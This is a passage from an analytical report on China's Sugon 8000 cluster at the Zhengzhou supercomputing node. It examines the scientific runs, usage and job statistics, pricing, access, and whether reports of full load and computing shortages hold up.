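The other run used more than 10,000 cards and AI to simulate turbulence in a channel. Its friction Reynolds number was about 16,000, which means that half the channel's height was about 16,000 times the tiny distance over which friction acts beside the wall. The simulation is difficult because it has to deal with whirls across that whole range of sizes, which also occurs in the air around large aircraft. Zhao described the result as "high-fidelity", but didn't explain what the AI did or compare the flow with measurements. If the AI replaced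 the calculation of the smallest whirls, the accuracy depends on how well its training covered them.

The 100 trillion cells reported in July may have come from a short test that Sugon later dropped, or the figure may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The reason is unclear from the public reports.

### The other applications from October

Sugon presented ten applications at the October conference in Shenzhen, including the MatPL run and the two flow simulations. The others vary widely in how close they are to a usable or checkable result.

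The most practical run uses a forecast model from the China Meteorological Administration to calculate ten days of global weather on a five-kilometre grid in under an hour. One of 赵's October articles calls this "kilometre-scale", which overstates its resolution. A 1.5-kilometre grid needs roughly 37 times as much computation, because it has 11 times as many columns of air and its time steps have to be about a third as long. SD3 does that computation in 70 minutes on a quarter of the machine, so the five-kilometre forecast is useful but not an extreme test of the hardware.

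The ocean model swLFS has a grid spacing of one kilometre, and its developers report that its five-day forecasts are more accurate than those of Mercator, a leading European system. This accuracy claim is closer to a scientific result than a cell count is, because other oceanographers can check the forecasts against measurements from ships and buoys.

Fudan University's "digital twin brain" is a simulated network with as many neurons as a human brain. Press reports give it 100 billion neurons, but 卢 notes that the university's own figure is 86 billion, with 100 trillion connections. An earlier version from 2024 took 70 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Feng Jianfeng, who leads the project, wants the new version to run as fast as a real brain, but 赵's articles don't say how close it is. According to Bu, communication takes up 90% or even 95% of some brain-like calculations,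 so a published run time for the new version would be a much better test of the Zhengzhou cluster's network than the FeMoco run. It would be a weaker test of how well the simulation matches a brain, since a simulation with the right number of neurons doesn't necessarily behave like a brain.

The National Astronomical Observatories simulated the development of the universe by tracking 4.2 trillion dark matter particles. Cosmologists compare such simulations with maps of real galaxies, which could produce a scientific finding. So far, the reports include only the number of particles and praise from unnamed foreign scholars.

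China Agricultural University's "virtual maize" is supposed to shorten breeding from more than ten years to a few. This must be a prediction, because the machine had been running for only eight months. A project that combined the machine with Jiuzhang, a Chinese quantum computer that calculates with light, simulated biological molecules totalling 5.22 billion atoms, but 赵 describes it as a test of scaling. The last of the ten is seismic imaging for the oil company Sinopec. 卢 reports that it made development work on one kind of wave calculation at least 30% more efficient, which is the smallest improvement on the list and one of the most believable.

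None of these reports describes a new physical law, material, drug or mechanism, which isn't surprising so soon after the opening because analysing a large simulation can take years. Still, almost all the "world firsts" in the October coverage are firsts in size, resolution or speed.

### How many applications run on it

The application counts look contradictory, but most of them fit together as stages of increasing difficulty.

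| Stage | Number of applications | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the machine | nearly 1,000 | July and October |
| Optimised for it | over 300 | July and October |
| Extended to 10,000 cards | over 70 | July |
| Run on the "full system" | over 20 | October |

An adapted program runs on the machine, while an optimised one has also had its slow parts sped up. On this reading, about one program in three has been optimised and one in fifty has used the full system. Sugon hasn't published a list or defined the terms, and Zhao calls the thousand programs "deeply" adapted, which makes the difference between adapted and optimised less clear.

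師 and 郭 reported nearly 1,000 adapted applications on 20 July, eleven days after the node formally opened. Oddly, 赵 gave the same number in October as the total since the July opening. Either most of the work was finished before July or nobody had updated the figure. The count of 300 optimised programs also stayed the same between 陈's article in July and Wang and Ma's in October.

"Full system" probably means fewer than 100,000 cards. Zhao wrote that the large runs among the ten October applications mostly used between 40,000 and 90,000 cards, and Zhou and colleagues used "full machine" to mean 45,056. Runs that used every card available in spring may therefore count as full-system runs, even though the machine has since more than doubled in size.

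## Records of who uses the machine and for what

The record-setting runs occupied tens of thousands of cards for short periods. Ordinary use is harder to describe because the operators publish the number of users and jobs but not the computing time each kind of work gets.

Most usage figures cover the whole National Supercomputing Internet, and only a few are specific to Zhengzhou. 师 and 郭 gave network totals in July. According to 每日经济新闻's *国家超算互联网用户突破170万* (2026), Cao Zhennan, by then a vice-president of Sugon, gave newer totals on 12 September. The job counts for the Zhengzhou node come from People's Daily.

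| | Whole network | Zhengzhou node |
|---|---|---|
| GPU cards | over 250,000 | 100,000 |
| CPU cores | over 3.5 million | no figure |
| Registered users | 1.4 million in July, 1.7 million in September | no figure |
| Website visits per month | 11.3 million | no figure |
| Jobs per day | over 300,000 | over 150,000 |
| Jobs on the busiest day | over 1 million | over 500,000 |
| Jobs since opening | over 270 million | no figure |

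Registered users aren't necessarily active. 杨 reported that the network had just over a million registered users at the end of 2025. It gained about 400,000 in the next seven months, then another 300,000 in under eight weeks, after it began giving new users free computing time. Its app store had taken about 240,000 orders by September, so at most one user in seven had ever ordered anything there.

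The job totals are consistent with one another. 杨 put the total at 196 million at the end of 2025, so the network ran about 74 million more jobs by 12 September, or 290,000 a day. It had averaged about 310,000 a day in the 21 months from its opening to the end of 2025. The daily average therefore didn't rise in the year when Sugon connected 100,000 new cards. Jobs on the new cards may be larger, or users may have moved existing work to them.

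### What "full load" means

Some articles credit CCTV with the report that the node was full in its first week, including *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群曙光8000投用，十万卡算力中心将在全国批量复制吗？* by 新机发布台 (2026), which is labelled as AI-written. The figures date back to at least 18 July, three weeks before that article, when they were released as operating data at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Eastmoney published a short notice that afternoon, *曙光8000上线首周实现满载运行* (2026), and the news site Qianlong published a longer promotional version that evening, *曙光8000上线首周即需求爆满* (2026). Sugon was exhibiting the machine at the conference, so the broadcaster and the newspapers probably all relied on Sugon's own count.

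The longer version includes a heat map of the nodes but doesn't give the percentage of cards in use. It also says that users don't have to queue, but if every card were busy, a new job would have to wait or push out another one. "Full load" therefore probably means only that the machine was very busy.

Even an exact usage percentage wouldn't show how much useful arithmetic the cards did. A scheduler normally counts a card as occupied once a job has reserved it, even if it is waiting for data. The plasma run that was slower on eight cards than on one would have counted as eight occupied cards.

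Job counts are even less informative. The 100,000 cards supply 2.4 million card-hours a day, so 150,000 jobs would use 16 card-hours each on average if every card were busy. On the day with 500,000 jobs, the average can't have been more than 4.8. A language-model training run on 10,000 cards uses 240,000 card-hours a day, a tenth of the machine's capacity, and may count as a single job. A student who tests 1,000 molecules for a minute each can add 1,000 jobs to the total while using about 17 card-hours.

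### A cancer-research example

师 and 郭 describe an AI research institute in Henan that is building a database of immune targets for the main cancers in China. The targets are features of tumour cells that a treatment could train the immune system to attack. 师 and 郭 report that one training run for the project's model needs about 500 GPUs working together and 400,000 card-hours.

That is 800 hours, or 33 days, on 500 cards. With perfect scaling, it would take 6 hours and 40 minutes on 60,000 cards and four hours on the full machine.

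No user would get that speed, because the operators would have to clear everyone else's work off the machine and the program would scale badly. Suppose each training step takes one second on 500 cards, including 0.05 seconds of communication that more cards can't shorten. On 60,000 cards, the other 0.95 seconds would shrink to 0.008 seconds, but the whole step would take 0.058 seconds. The run would last about 46 hours and use 2.8 million card-hours, seven times as many as on 500 cards.

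The institute had been renting commercial GPUs in small lots, and its main complaint was that its runs stopped when the owners took cards back or other customers got ahead of it in the queue. It also couldn't run several projects at once.

For a laboratory like this, 500 cards reserved for 33 days would be more useful than a few hours on a record-size machine. Hardware faults would be manageable. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a run of that size, about 400,000 card-hours, would be interrupted about eight times, and the program could restart from a checkpoint each time. A checkpoint wouldn't help much if the laboratory lost access to the cards for a week. The Zhengzhou machine could in principle host 200 such runs at once, which may be its most valuable use for medical research.

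The institute's researchers expect more computing power to change antibody design as well, from one candidate every few weeks to tens of thousands screened a day. The comparison is misleading, because most of the antibodies that a program screens will never become serious candidates. 师 and 郭 also don't report a completed run of this kind at the node. One of the researchers argued more convincingly that people with little computing power avoid questions that need a lot of it.

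### How far it is a science machine

Sugon promotes the cluster for research, commercial language models and industrial simulation, although China Daily described it in April as dedicated to AI for science.

The machine has real and varied scientific users, including the groups behind the ten applications that Zhao described in October and Sun Jian of Tsinghua University, who wants to model 800 kilometres of the lower Yellow River on a one-metre grid. Earlier models used cells tens of metres wide, too coarse to show the eddies that move sediment and reshape the riverbed. According to Zhao, an AI model first picks out the most likely shapes of the riverbed, and a conventional simulation then tests them in detail. This suits a machine built for both kinds of work. The job is very large, because going from ten-metre to one-metre cells multiplies their number by 100 and usually requires shorter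 time steps too.

Industrial use is less well documented. Zhengzhou Daily (2026) reported in March that xFusion, a local computer maker, had used the node's computing power to launch a workstation that helps carmakers simulate crashes. The newspaper says the workstation cut the design time for a single component by 47%. A workstation does much of its computing at the engineer's desk, so it is unclear how much the node contributed to that gain.

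Language models may well use more of the machine than the scientific headlines suggest. Li Bin told the China Securities Journal that the 10,000-card runs by Chinese AI companies were complete pre-training runs, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The runs covered language models, semantic models and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. Li also said the machine was serving more than 400 models online.

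A two-hour scientific run on 90,000 cards uses 180,000 card-hours. A training run on 10,000 cards uses 240,000 card-hours in a day, and in a month it uses as much as 40 of those scientific runs.

The claim that the machine could meet 5–10% of China's demand for tokens also comes from Li, who said this would require the whole machine to do nothing else. The claim describes the machine's capacity, not its present use.

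The claimed share is plausible. 金融界's *国家超算互联网注册用户超170万，日均作业数超30万个、峰值超100万个* (2026), another AI-written article, quotes the engineer Wu Hequan as saying China consumed 140 trillion tokens a day in March. Five to ten per cent of that is 7 to 14 trillion, or between 810 and 1,620 tokens per second for each of the 100,000 cards. In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported about 1,850 output tokens per second for each NVIDIA H800 it used. The BW1000 has roughly half that card's AI speed and memory bandwidth, so the lower figure is realistic for a well-tuned model. The higher figure would be easier to reach if the total includes users' input, which models process much faster than they generate output. Demand has probably also grown since March, which would lower the machine's share.

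The public figures don't show how the machine's time is divided. The closest figure comes from Bu Jingde of Sugon, who told 卢 that more than 40% of the applications need simulation and AI together. This is a share of programs, so a program that ran once counts as much as one that runs every day. It also doesn't separate science from business, since both carmakers and physicists can combine simulation with AI.

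The node's operators could easily publish how its computing time is divided, because a scheduler already records how long each job uses its accelerator cards. The US Energy Department's INCITE programme publishes the computing time it awards to each research project. Until the node's operators publish similar figures, it is safer to describe the node as "a national computing service with many scientific users" than as "a science machine".

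### Prices and access

The service is open to universities, companies and individuals, according to 智东西. Guo Qing, the network's chief engineer, told People's Daily that users range from secondary-school pupils to professional researchers and that their average age keeps falling.

SCNet's English-language page offers AI computing, conventional supercomputing, storage, and cloud and physical servers, but doesn't show prices. 赵 reported that the free package for new users is worth about 1,000 yuan and contains 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens and 500 gigabytes of storage. If the tokens and storage were worth nothing, a card-hour would cost about 5 yuan (70 US cents), so the real list price should be lower, unless the 1,000 yuan already includes a discount.

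At 5 yuan per card-hour, the cancer institute's training run would cost 2 million yuan. A user who completed a research profile and recruited 50 friends, the maximum rewarded, would have 1,220 free card-hours, or 0.3% of what the run needs.

Teams that submit examples of their AI or AI-for-science work can apply for larger grants of up to 1,000 cards and at least 100 million tokens. 赵 doesn't report how long a team may keep the cards. The duration matters because 1,000 cards would supply only 24,000 card-hours in a day, and would need about 17 days to finish the cancer run.

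Henan also issues computing vouchers to reduce costs for small and medium-sized companies. 师 and 郭 put the limit at 50 million yuan a year for the whole province. The vouchers could make a difference to a small company, but they can't pay for much of the cluster's capacity. At 5 yuan per card-hour, 50 million yuan would pay for 10 million card-hours, or about four days of the full machine.

The rules for foreign users are unclear. An English-language page suggests that the network wants foreign users, and Mei Jianping, a former science ministry official who helps lead the project, told Yang that the node would connect computing resources and demand in China "and even" worldwide, but neither statement gives foreigners a right to apply. All the users named in the reports are Chinese. LineShine's outside users show that foreign access to a large Chinese machine is possible. A foreign group interested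 in Zhengzhou would have to ask the operators about identity checks, payment and limits on moving data across the border.

### Idle centres and scarce computing power

By the time the node opened, there had been reports of both a surplus and a shortage of computing power in China. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. 杨 wrote in February 2026 that many centres still had idle machines because supply was poorly matched to demand and because hardware and software didn't work together.

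Reports of computing shortages became more prominent in 2026. In April, Chik cited Beijing Daily as reporting that researchers lacked computing power for AI for science. 中华网 reported that on the afternoon of 8 July, the day before the node formally opened, so many people used Tencent's new Hy3 model in one Tencent product that over half of requests had to queue. Tencent had added enough capacity by the next day, so this is better evidence of a sudden rush than of a lasting shortage.

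Card shortages and idle cards can exist at once because spare cards in one place often can't replace missing cards in another. If 100 centres each have 1,000 cards and use half of them, 50,000 cards are idle, but none of those centres can host a 10,000-card training run. Some of the cards may also lack the software that customers need. 新机发布台, citing the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, reports that in 2026 large advanced clusters were hard to book while some computing parks in Inner Mongolia were less than half used.

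Li Bin told 智东西 that shortages and surpluses may come and go, but that China has had too little computing power overall for several years. Li told the China Securities Journal that this year's demand comes largely from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps and use many tokens. Li conceded that some people may exaggerate the demand, but said that "at least" for now it isn't a bubble. Li's employer sells computers, so Li has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The growth in token use supports Li's view for language models, but it doesn't show that every new centre will find customers.

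The Zhengzhou machine was full in its first week, but this is only modest evidence of demand because some of the work may have been free. The 300,000 users who joined the network between late July and mid-September were entitled to as many as 60 million free card-hours in total, enough to fill the machine for 25 days. Many probably used little of their allowance, and some may have run their jobs at other centres.

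Paid use would be much stronger evidence. A rough upper estimate from Hygon's sales figures is 81,500 yuan per accelerator. At 5 yuan an hour, a card at that price would need nearly two years of uninterrupted paid use to cover its cost, not counting electricity, staff and the rest of the cluster. The state may reasonably accept a loss on a machine that serves research, as governments do with supercomputers elsewhere, but a commercial copy would need customers who keep paying after their free hours run out.
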